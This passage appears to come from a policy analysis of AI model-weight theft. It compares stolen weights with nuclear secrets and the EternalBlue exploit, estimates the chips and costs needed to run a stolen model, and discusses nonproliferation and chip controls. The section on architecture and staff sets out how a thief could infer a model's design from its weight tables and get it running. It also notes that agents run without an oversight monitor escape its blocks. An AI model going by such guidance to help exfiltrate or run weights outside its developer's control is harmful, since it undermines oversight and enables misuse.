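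Leaks and thefts also require different precautions. Meta could have prevented the LLaMA leak by letting researchers use the models on its own servers, though this would have limited the research somewhat, and Mistral could have done the same for its early customers. Keeping the files in-house does not stop an intruder who can reach them there. Intruders have already got into the systems of large AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, cites a break-in to Microsoft's email. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are little help in estimating how often such an intruder would reach the weights.

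The record is also skewed towards leakers who want an audience, like the people who posted the LLaMA and Mistral files. A list of public cases would probably look the same whether secret thefts by governments were rare or common.

Some incidents called model theft in 2026 involved no loss of weights. Anthropic accused Chinese firms of using large networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities, which is described as "AI Model Theft" in the headline of the OECD entry. This is distillation, which does not copy the weights. The unauthorised users of Mythos never had its weights either.

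## Earlier cases of copied secrets: bomb designs and cyber weapons

A sceptic could say that stolen weights are nothing new, because governments have been losing copyable secrets for as long as nuclear weapons have existed. A bomb design is also information, just as easy to copy and as hard to recall as weights are, yet nuclear controls have worked reasonably well.

Writers on AI policy have drawn different lessons from this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear experience to AI. One, by the philosopher Toby Ord, looks at Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the bomb. Ord argues that key ideas in AI would leak to rivals even under security as tight as that of Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed. Another, by Sastry and colleagues, argues that the release of trained weights has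 no direct nuclear parallel. Both could be right if ideas leak in either field but weights contain something that a bomb design lacks.

### Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, spied for the Soviet Union. He gave it the design of the plutonium bomb, including a sketch with the important dimensions, according to *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article about the historian David Holloway's book on the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

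Most estimates of the time Fuchs saved are around one or two years. Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave that range in November 1950, according to the newspaper report *GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY* (Papers Past). Georgy Flerov, a physicist who had worked on the Soviet bomb, put it at one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years. Fuchs told his interrogators that he had saved the Soviet Union at least a year. Carnegie Quarterly relays an estimate that without any espionage, the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, which would mean that spying as a whole saved roughly one and a half to three years.

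In October 1946, more than three years before Fuchs confessed, American intelligence analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to the CIA. The first Soviet test came a few months before 1950. This is consistent with spying having saved the Soviet Union a modest amount of time, but the analysts had very little evidence for their forecast.

The saving is hard to measure because Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet project, used Fuchs's reports largely to check his own scientists' work. He suspected that the reports were a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, could not tell his colleagues about the spying, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and let them work out the details. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway recounts that an earlier British report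 on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it for a year. Beria distrusted the source, and the German army was advancing on the city. Someone who steals model weights can settle most such doubts in an afternoon by running the model.

Fuchs could not supply any plutonium either. In August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where they would find enough uranium to make it. The Atomic Heritage Foundation gives official figures of over 600,000 people in the Soviet project by 1951, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium.

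The scramble for uranium at the end of the war shows how material differs from information. Soviet scientists found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov reckoned that it saved them a year in building their first experimental reactor. American troops had found and removed 1,000 tons elsewhere in what would become the Soviet zone, so the Soviet Union could not use it. Fuchs's sketch, by contrast, was useful to Moscow even though Los Alamos still had the original.

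The United States also spent most of its bomb budget on producing fissile material. Stephen Schwartz's *Atomic Audit* (1998) attributes more than 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's spending up to the end of 1945 to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made this material, and about 4 per cent to Los Alamos. Fuchs also passed on some of what he knew about enriching uranium, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own plants.

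### An article the government could not suppress

In 1979 the American government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's author, Howard Morland, was a freelance journalist with little scientific training and no access to classified documents. He had spent six months piecing it together from public sources, visits to weapons plants and interviews.

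In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the judge, Warren (1979), temporarily banned publication of the article. He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would also need a large, sophisticated industry and resourceful scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and get the bomb sooner. To show how long a simple mistake can last, he described an oversight by French physicists in the 1930s that no one in the field noticed for about a year.

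According to History Today, Soviet scientists later gave a similar account, saying that espionage had helped them avoid false trails but left many questions for them to answer.

The ban lasted six months. On 16 September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, published a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. Hansen had worked out his own design without seeing Morland's. The government then gave up its case, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue.

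Officials had been more successful in 1950, when they asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine agreed, and it recalled and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed. A recall was possible because the publisher knew how many copies there were and presumably where to find them. By 1979 destroying copies would not have been enough, since people were arriving at similar answers independently.

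Weights are harder to discover independently, because nobody could work out the trillion numbers in another company's model by reading and thinking, as Hansen could with the principles of a bomb.

Since then, only India and North Korea have claimed a first hydrogen bomb test, and many outside experts doubt India's claim. This fits Warren's view that a country needs far more than the idea to build a hydrogen bomb, but it does not prove that the article was harmless, because few countries were trying to build one.

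### Bomb designs as computer files

The objection is strongest when the bomb design is a computer file. A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, also ran a smuggling network that sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his sons Urs and Marco worked for the network.

Investigators found digital weapon designs on the Tinners' computers. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, wrote in 2008 that they included a design for a more compact and advanced warhead than the one in the papers Libya handed over when it gave up its programme. The IAEA noted the same year that much of the network's sensitive information was electronic, which made it easier to use and pass on.

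In May 2008 the Swiss government announced that it had destroyed the files. Less than a year later it admitted that copies of some of them had turned up in the federal prosecutors' archive. A government that had overlooked copies in its own archive had little hope of finding any that members of the network had made in other countries, and nobody could establish how many there were.

These files had all the properties that make stolen weights hard to recall. Nuclear controls survived because they focus on fissile material, which the files could not supply. No public evidence connects the files to a finished weapon, although a government that had used them would probably not admit it.

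### How much know-how a design leaves out

In the 1960s, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment to try to find out how much protection secrecy about bomb designs gave. It asked young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive using only unclassified information. Three people took part, though not all of them for the whole time. After about three person-years, they had a plutonium bomb design that experts reportedly thought would work.

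This suggests that a capable country could develop a bomb without a spy like Fuchs. But the physicists did all their work on paper. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing and the laboratory's staff told them what the result would be. They never had to make a component or find out why one had failed.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi put much more weight on practical experience in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and from working with others who have it, and that they cannot fully write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapon designers and concluded that their work depended on tacit judgement. If states stopped designing and testing weapons for long enough, they argued, this skill would be lost as the people who had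 it died. Nuclear weapons would then in a sense be "uninvented", and a state that wanted them back would have to rediscover much of how to make them.

They also pointed out that later nuclear programmes generally took longer than the Manhattan Project to produce a first bomb, even though those countries knew a bomb was possible and some had stolen or published information. If written knowledge had been enough, they should have been quicker. This evidence is suggestive at best, because most of these countries also had less money and industry than the United States, and the Soviet Union was short of uranium.

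The two studies are compatible if a credible design is fairly easy to work out but a working bomb takes hands-on practice. Training a leading AI model also takes a lot of practice, through which engineers learn which data to use and how to rescue a training run that is going wrong. A thief who takes the weights does not acquire that skill but can still use the model. A model is therefore harder to "uninvent" than a bomb, because the file would still run even if everyone who knew how to train it retired.

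### EternalBlue

The closest digital precedent is a stolen cyber weapon, because it is finished software. EternalBlue was an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed it to break into computers running Microsoft Windows, and reportedly used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit online. Nobody has publicly established how the group got it.

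Four weeks later, on 12 May, a program called WannaCry began spreading with a copy of EternalBlue. It locked up files and demanded a ransom, and it reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England, and the British health department later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage run to several billion dollars.

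NotPetya followed on 27 June. It began in Ukraine, made infected computers unusable and spread to companies around the world. The shipping firm Maersk alone expected to lose up to $300 million, and the White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. If they were right, two of America's adversaries had used an American weapon within eleven weeks of the leak. By comparison, the Soviet Union took about four years to test a bomb after receiving the design from Fuchs.

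The leak did not cause all of these losses. NotPetya also stole passwords from the computers it infected and used them to spread to patched machines, so it would have done some damage without EternalBlue.

In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a hacking group that other researchers have linked to China, had been using versions of related NSA tools since at least March 2016, before the leak. Symantec thought Buckeye might have reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack. Buckeye used the tools against a small number of targets, and nothing like WannaCry happened until the Shadow Brokers made such tools available to everyone.

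### Whether anything works like a patch for a stolen model

Microsoft could not recall EternalBlue, but it could make every copy less useful by releasing a patch for the flaw the exploit depended on. EternalBlue did not work on a computer once the patch was installed. Even so, hundreds of thousands of computers were still vulnerable when WannaCry began spreading 59 days after the patch's release.

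The owner of a stolen model has no equivalent remedy, because the owner's updates do not reach the thief's copy and the model's abilities do not depend on one flaw that somebody else can fix. Defenders can instead protect the things that people might use the model to attack.

Software is the most promising case. The owner of a model that is good at finding flaws can use it to search common programs and have the flaws fixed, preferably before anyone steals the model. Suppose the model can find 1,000 serious flaws, developers fix 900 of them in time, and nine in ten computers receive the fixes. The thief then has 100 flaws that work on any computer running the affected software, and 900 that still work on a tenth of them. This is much better than having no head start, but it protects computers much less completely than a patch for one exploit does, and new software will bring new flaws.

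Other dangers are harder to fix in advance. If a stolen model helped someone make a virus, the weakness would be in the human immune system, and even a fast vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. There is also nothing to patch when a rival uses a stolen model to speed up its own research, because the rival isn't attacking anything. The copy loses value to that rival only as better models appear.

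### Which part of the capability the copy contained

| Case | What the copy contained | What its holder still needed | What could make it less useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | A plutonium bomb design | Uranium, reactors, plutonium, people able to build the bomb | Denying access to material |
| *The Progressive* | The principles of a hydrogen bomb | A large weapons industry and skilled scientists | Denying access to material |
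| The Tinner files | Digital weapon designs | Fissile material and people able to build the bomb | Denying access to material |
| EternalBlue | A finished exploit | A computer and vulnerable targets | A patch |
| Stolen weights | A trained model | Chips and software to run it | Fixing likely targets; better models |

The sceptic is right that people could always copy nuclear secrets, and the Tinner files show that a bomb design can be as impossible to recall as a model. But in all three nuclear cases, whoever held the copied design still had to make fissile material, the most expensive part of building a bomb. The most expensive step in building a model is training, and the developer has already paid for that by the time a thief copies the weights.

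EternalBlue resembles stolen weights more closely, because its new holders did not have to repeat the NSA's work. But its uses were much narrower, since an exploit targets one kind of vulnerability and a capable model can help its holder look for others.

A stolen bomb design is a worse loss in one respect, because it stays useful for longer. The bomb that Fuchs described would still destroy a city today, while the LLaMA models that leaked in 2023 are already far behind the best. A stolen model is most valuable when it is new, which is also when its holder has the least work left to do before using it. The chips needed to run it are the nearest equivalent to the plutonium that the holder of a bomb design still needs, but a thief may be able to rent chips by the hour.

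## What a holder of stolen weights still needs

A thief who is short of chips could still run the model on a single server for a few people, but offering it to the public takes a data centre full of servers. The other objections to treating stolen weights as a finished weapon are that the thief also needs software that fits the model and engineers who can get it working, and that newer models will overtake the copy within months.

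### Running one copy

A large model answers quickly only if its weights are in the memory of the chips that do the calculations, called accelerators. The H200, an accelerator from the American chip maker NVIDIA, has 141 gigabytes of memory. One of the company's servers holds eight of them, for a total of

8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes.

The one-terabyte model from the earlier copying example fits on one server, leaving 128 gigabytes for the intermediate results it stores while processing each request. If each weight takes two bytes instead of one, the thief needs two servers. If each takes half a byte, four accelerators are enough, though the answers may get slightly worse.

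Speed is not much of a problem either. Each H200 can read 4.8 terabytes of memory per second, so eight can read 38.4. If the GPUs have to read every weight once for each token, they can produce at most 38 tokens, or about 29 words, per second for one user. Few people read that fast. Many leading models use only some of their weights for each token, which makes them faster, and a server can process several requests in the same pass through the weights.

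The server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Rental prices vary, but at an assumed $3 an hour per accelerator, eight would cost $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year.

RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. (RAND converts this to $0.0065 "per word", which must mean per thousand words.) At that rate, a small group generating a million words a day would pay under $7 a day. A thief with a half-idle server would pay more per word than a busy company does, but the bill would still be small.

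### Serving millions of people or running thousands of agents

At the same price per word, a public service would be expensive to run. If 100 million people each asked for 1,000 words a day, the service would cost about $670,000 a day at RAND's upper figure, or $243 million a year, which is more than the reported cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues more generally that a thief who used a stolen model on a scale comparable to today's leading models would spend most of the money on inference, and much more than the model cost to train.

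AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools, need a lot of computing too. About 30,000 of them were at work at any given time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, who drew on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If one eight-accelerator server could run 20 agents at once, 30,000 agents would need

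30,000 ÷ 20 = 1,500 servers,

with 12,000 accelerators between them. They would draw about 15 megawatts before cooling, and cost some $315 million a year at the same assumed rent. If each server could manage only five agents, all of these figures would be four times as high. A thief could not hide a data centre of that size in an office, and might struggle to rent one without attracting questions.

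Heavy use by researchers is also expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices it charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. A rival laboratory that stole the weights would pay for chips rather than list prices, but it would need more than a few servers to match this use.

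### If models need more computing for each answer

Ord thinks stealing weights could become less worthwhile over time. Since late 2024, developers have improved their models partly by letting them work longer on each question. If this replaced larger training runs, more of a model's performance would depend on computing that the user pays for, which a thief does not get with the weights.

He offers a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference counts as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. A hundredfold increase in inference is two tenfold steps, so it is worth

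10^(0.7 × 2) ≈ 25

times as much training. A thief who could not afford the extra inference would therefore get a model that performed as if its developer had used a twenty-fifth of the training computing. Even the owner could run only a hundredth as many copies at once.

This argument assumes that the computing used to train models levels off at about the amount used for GPT-4, but there are signs that it has not. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 15 times as much computing to train as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released less than five months earlier. However, Epoch AI labels the Grok 4 figure speculative, and the two models come from different companies.

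Developers can also use extra inference during training, which Ord treats separately. They let a model work on a problem for a long time, then train it or a successor to give the better answer directly. AlphaGo Zero, for example, which plays the board game Go, searched through many possible moves and countermoves, then trained its network to predict the moves the search favoured. Anyone who steals weights made this way gets the benefit of that computing without paying for it.

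Costlier inference protects against some uses better than others. The small group that wanted a million words a day would pay up to about $670 instead of $7 if each answer took 100 times as much computing. That would rule out casual use but not a serious criminal operation. The thief can also save the extra computing for a few important problems. Ord expects extra computing to help most where a solution is easy to check, as in some mathematics and programming, although many methods stop improving beyond a certain point. Searching for software flaws is this kind of problem, because an attacker can test whether an exploit works.

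### Which uses need scale

One copy of a recent model can do a good deal of skilled work. METR, which tests AI models, measures the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found a length of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. A thief with one server could give the model such tasks day and night, even if many attempts failed.

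Fraud needs relatively little computing. A million personalised emails of 200 words each would total 200 million words. A server writing 20 emails at a time, at the top speed worked out above, would finish in about four days, for some $2,300 in rent. The criminals would still have to get the emails past spam filters and collect the money.

| Use of a stolen model | Computing needed | Other limits |
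|---|---|---|
| Looking for flaws in one company's software | One server | Access to the software; patches |
| Advice on making a dangerous virus | One server | A laboratory, materials and practical skill |
| A million personalised fraud emails | One server for a few days | Spam filters; collecting the money |
| Looking for flaws in most widely used software | Many servers, or a long time | Checking and using the results |
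| Speeding up a large AI research programme | A data centre | Researchers; chips for training |
| A chatbot for a whole population | One or more data centres | Customers; newer rivals |

The uses that need many servers are mostly commercial or national, and they include most of the benefits that lead companies to build these models. Several of the worst harms need only one server. A shortage of chips is therefore more likely to stop a thief from taking over the AI market than from launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon.

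### Architecture, software and staff

To run stolen weights, engineers have to load them into a program that carries out the right calculations in the right order, and for that they need the model's architecture. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and says a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

The weights come in large tables, and a holder can infer much of the model's design from the tables' dimensions. If one table has 100,000 rows and 12,288 columns, the model probably has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and represents each one internally as 12,288 numbers. Counting the repeated groups of tables gives the number of layers.

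Other details do not show up in the dimensions. Models divide some of their calculations among parallel units called attention heads, and 12,288 numbers could be split into 96 heads of 128 each or 192 heads of 64 each. The thief can test each guess by running the model on ordinary text, because a badly wrong setting usually produces nonsense. The thief also needs the tokeniser, a small file that records which piece of text each token stands for. Without it, the model's output is a list of meaningless numbers. An insider could copy the missing files.

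The LLaMA leak makes running stolen weights look easier than it would be with a closed model, because Meta had already published the code for running LLaMA. Free software now runs many open-weight models, and a thief could adapt it if the stolen model had a similar design. An unusual design would take longer. A few good engineers might be enough to get one slow copy working. A service for millions of users also needs people who can divide the work among thousands of chips and keep the service running when some chips fail.

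AI does not yet remove the need for these people. OpenAI estimates that its agents, working alone, succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks involving monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those involving writing code for inference and serving. These tasks came from a leading AI laboratory, so they were probably harder than getting a single copy of a model to run. Skilled engineers with AI help would also do better than the agents did alone.

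A thief who runs many agents would also need a way to supervise them. At Anthropic, a monitor checks every action on the platform before an agent carries it out. According to Raj, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August 2026, or more than 21,000 in the month. Some of the blocked actions may have been harmless. Without a similar monitor, the thief's agents could carry out all such actions, possibly harming the thief.

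### How quickly a stolen model ages

Leading models do not stay ahead for long. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

A stolen model isn't necessarily obsolete after seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change at the top, however small, and some of the differences are within the margin of error. In its figures, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.29 and Claude Fable 5 scores 161.00, a difference that would hardly matter to someone who had stolen either one.

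The date when an equally good model becomes free to download matters more to the thief. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scores 150.00. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in April 2026 and scores 151.41. A thief who took GPT-5 on its release day would have had about eight months before anyone could download a model with a similar score, although Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a shorter general lag of four months. The stolen copy might still be better at particular tasks.

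The money a thief saves by copying a model instead of training one also shrinks over time. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that better methods and cheaper chips cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability by a factor of about four each year. At that rate, copying a model that cost $200 million to train saves $200 million at first, $50 million after one year and $12.5 million after two.

### What an old model can still do

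A model's abilities do not decline with age, so a copy of GPT-5 taken in August 2025 will be able to do the same things in 2030. Its commercial value falls faster than its capacity for harm, because customers compare it with newer models. A hospital with unpatched software is just as vulnerable to the old model after a better one is released.

Defences also improve, but at different speeds. Newer models can help companies fix the flaws that an old one would find, and help email providers recognise fraud. An attacker with a two-year-old model may fail against a well-run bank but still badly damage a small business that rarely updates its computers. An old model's advice in biology might stay dangerous for longer, because defences against a new virus improve more slowly than software security.

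Once somebody publishes the weights of a model with the same dangerous abilities, the theft adds little further danger, since criminals could use the free model instead. This limits how much harm can be blamed on the theft, but it does not reduce the total harm. If developers keep those abilities out of open-weight models, or stop publishing their best models, the stolen copy could keep its advantage for years.

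### A major state, a small state and a criminal group

A major state already has most of what it needs, including engineers who run its own models, so stolen weights mainly save it time. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. If China stole the best American model on its release day and needed two months to adapt it, it would typically have about five months of use before its own models caught up.

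Stealing a model would not give China any more chips, which American export controls make harder for it to buy. The stolen model would have to run on chips that China could otherwise use to run or train its own models. By Epoch AI's estimate, worldwide demand for inference appears to be growing much faster than supply. Using the model widely would also make the theft harder to keep secret. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model is running, describes large-scale inference as spread across rented accelerators, shared data centres and many locations. A state that wanted to hide its copy would probably keep it in a few guarded buildings and use it for intelligence, cyberattacks and research.

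Those uses worry specialists. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the top priority. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for security companies that could profit from the paper's recommendations, though such companies would not obviously profit from a government deterrence strategy.

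A small state would gain less in industry but could gain a lot in espionage. It could run about 2,000 agents on 100 servers, assuming 20 per server as before. The servers would draw about one megawatt and cost $21 million a year to rent, which many governments could afford. The state might have to hire engineers abroad, and it could not easily train a successor model, so its copy would fall behind newer models unless the state stole another. Because it could legally use open-weight models instead, theft makes sense mainly if the state needs an ability they lack or wants to use a closed model without the provider's monitoring and safeguards.

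A criminal group could afford a server and perhaps one or two good engineers, which is enough for fraud or for looking for ways into companies' networks. It would probably get the weights from an insider, another thief or a public leak rather than by breaking into a leading AI company itself. For most crimes, a free model would be cheaper and less likely to attract a large investigation. The exception is a model like Mythos, if it is far better at hacking than any model people can download. A group that obtained such a model's weights could also make money without running it, by selling the weights to a government or demanding a ransom from the owner.

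## What copying does to nonproliferation

Nuclear inspectors can discover a theft because taking material leaves less of it behind. They compare the amount a plant should hold with the amount it does hold, and a large enough gap needs an explanation. This method, called material accountancy, is the basis of the safeguards that the IAEA applies to declared nuclear material. It would not reveal that someone had copied a file of model weights, because copying leaves the original intact.

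### How inspectors account for nuclear material

A state first declares how much nuclear material it has and where, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The operator of each plant then records everything that enters and leaves. Typically once a year, the staff measure everything that is there. Inspectors check the records and remeasure some of the items, because an operator who had diverted material could also falsify the books.

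The calculation gives a figure known as material unaccounted for. The European Nuclear Society's *material unaccounted for*, a glossary entry, defines it as the difference between the real inventory and the stock in the account books. In full:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 900 and ships 850. It should have 450 kilograms left, but the staff find only 441:

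400 + 900 − 850 − 441 = 9 kilograms.

The IAEA's significant quantity, roughly what a first bomb might take, is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The plant is therefore missing enough plutonium for a bomb, at least on paper.

The plant may not have lost any plutonium. Some sticks to pipes, and no instrument is exact. If the year's measurements could be wrong by 2 kilograms in total, a gap of 9 kilograms is alarming, but if they could be wrong by 10, it may mean nothing. The possible error is larger in larger plants. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year with an error of half a per cent could be out by 40 kilograms, or five significant quantities, without any theft. Someone who stole small amounts over a long period could go unnoticed within that error, which is one reason inspectors also use seals and cameras.

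Iran's missing uranium worries people because it could amount to between ten and eleven significant quantities. If all 440.9 kilograms were enriched to 60 per cent, they would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235.

Inspectors cannot learn from accountancy who took the material or why, and the IAEA does not have to find out. Accountancy also does not cover material that a state never declared. Baker found that the older safeguards system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system. In every case Baker reviewed, the programme was discovered or abandoned before the state had a weapon.

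### The same sum for a file

Now suppose that a company keeps 200 authorised copies of its best model on servers in several data centres. During the year it adds 30 copies and deletes 20, and at the end its auditors find 210:

200 + 30 − 20 − 210 = 0.

If an intruder copied the file in June, the auditors would still count 210 and find nothing missing. Better measurement would not help, because the count is already exact. A plutonium thief has to keep the loss small enough to pass for measurement error, but copying weights removes nothing from the stock.

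The company can instead record who opened the file and how much data left the network, but these records have to be complete at the time. Staff who measure a plutonium stock in December can still find that some went missing in March, whereas a December check of the weights won't reveal a transfer that monitoring missed in March, because the original file is still there.

A government inspectorate for weights could still usefully check that companies restrict access, that their logs are hard to alter and that no unauthorised copies sit on their own servers. But it could not show that nothing has gone missing by checking the amount present against the records, as the IAEA does for a declared stock of plutonium.

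### The first-loss argument

Many people conclude that nonproliferation of weights has to prevent the first theft, because it can do little afterward. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, came close to this argument in a January 2025 rule. BIS wrote that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously", and judged the risk of diversion even greater for weights than for chips. "Instantaneously" is an exaggeration, since a file that may be a terabyte long takes time to send, but the delay would give the owner little protection.

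The argument starts from the aim of nonproliferation, which is to limit how many people or states hold a dangerous capability. Anyone with one stolen copy of a model's weights can make more for any number of others, and nobody can count those copies or get them all back. Governments therefore cannot control the spread after the first loss, and should put their effort into preventing that loss.

One readable copy of a model's weights can supply any number of holders, but a state that obtains a copy and keeps it secret adds only one holder. Once someone posts the weights publicly, nobody can count or retrieve the copies, though police may recover them all if they arrest a thief within hours of the theft.

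Much more doubtful is the step from "cannot get the copies back" to "cannot control the spread". Governments could prosecute people who trade in stolen weights, require hosting companies to remove them and threaten a state that passes them on. None of this would restore the owner's monopoly, but it might keep the number of holders low, and the number matters. Say that each holder independently has a 1 in 500 chance of using the model for a serious attack in a given year. The chance of at least one attack is then

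ten holders: 1 − 0.998¹⁰ ≈ 2 per cent;

a thousand holders: 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86 per cent.

The 1 in 500 figure is invented, and real holders differ a great deal. But anyone who thinks one failure equals total failure has to treat these two situations as the same.

A company that loses one set of weights still has good reason to protect its next model, which will usually be better. It should also keep protecting the stolen model, because even if a foreign state has kept its copy secret, a criminal group could steal another from the company. Nonproliferation comes closest to failing completely when somebody publishes a model with a dangerous ability that no freely available model has.

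Nuclear history supports part of the argument. If inspectors missed a secret plant, the world could still recover, because the state needed years to make its material and build a bomb, and other governments usually found out. A stolen model that already works can be used almost immediately. Policymakers had time to learn from Iraq's near success and tighten the rules before Iraq had a weapon, but a company that learns from the theft of its weights can only protect the next ones.

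Even so, a policy that relied on prevention alone would probably fail. Imagine five leading companies that each have a 95 per cent chance of getting through a year without losing a model. If their chances are independent, the probability that all five get through five years is

0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28, or 28 per cent.

With 99 per cent security each year it rises to about 78 per cent, which still leaves more than a one in five chance of a theft. The argument is right that a dollar will often do more before the first loss than after it. But it would be a mistake for governments to take this as a reason not to plan for the aftermath of a theft, when they might still have to fix software, warn hospitals and keep a secret copy from becoming public.

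### Chips as the countable input

The main alternative is to control the chips that train and run models. Hatz finds several proposals that treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material, including work by Sastry and colleagues (2024). Like fissile material, chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the most advanced ones.

The accountant's sum works again. If a data centre starts the year with 50,000 AI chips, receives 10,000, scraps 2,000 and has 57,900 at the end, then

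50,000 + 10,000 − 2,000 − 57,900 = 100 chips

are missing. Inspectors could in principle count them exactly, by serial number, which they cannot do with plutonium. The rule of January 2025 already contained something of this kind. Companies that used its exemption for chip manufacturing had to account for the controlled items entering and leaving each facility, and update their records at least every six months.

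Baker looked at how a treaty might use chips to verify rules on training large models, such as a rule that training must stop if a model's skill in cyberattacks reaches a certain level. Mechanisms built into the chips would help show whether a developer had complied, and inspectors would check that the mechanisms were present and that nobody had tampered with them. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those states overcame in nuclear arms control. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they based nuclear weapons. Disclosing the locations of data centres would be a smaller concession. By his rough calculations, inspections would also cost no more than those states already accept for nuclear nonproliferation.

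However, the preparation is substantial. When Baker wrote, it still included research into ways to inspect chips at an acceptable price without exposing the owner's secrets. States would also have to care enough about AI security to accept the inspections. In some respects, chips are harder to police than uranium. They emit no radiation that would reveal them, ordinary businesses buy them in large numbers, and customers can use them remotely from another country. BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where the controls did not apply.

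The comparison between chips and uranium no longer holds once a model is trained, which is why Sastry and colleagues see no direct nuclear parallel to the release of trained weights. Enriched uranium ends up inside the bomb, so a government that controls the uranium also controls every bomb made from it. Chips stay in the data centre, while the finished model can be copied elsewhere over a network. Controlling chips can therefore limit who trains a frontier model, but not who holds a copy of one.

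Nonproliferation could still limit who runs a stolen copy, but only if the controls covered very small numbers of chips. Losing 100 chips would hardly matter to a developer who needs tens of thousands for training, but 100 chips would fill twelve eight-chip servers, each able to run a stolen model. A "significant quantity" of chips would therefore have to be thousands for training and about eight for running a stolen model.

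The January 2025 rule shows that BIS aimed to limit training. It let a buyer outside China and other countries of concern acquire up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power, each year without a licence. BIS considered this well below the amount needed to train the most advanced models. An NVIDIA H200 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the exemption came to roughly 1,700 chips, or more than 200 servers. The limit is sensible for training, but it would not stop a buyer from running stolen weights.

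*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, combines the two approaches. It proposes nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors, and deterrence to deal with rival great powers. According to Hatz, the proposed nonproliferation measures are security for computing hardware, protection of model weights and technical measures against misuse.

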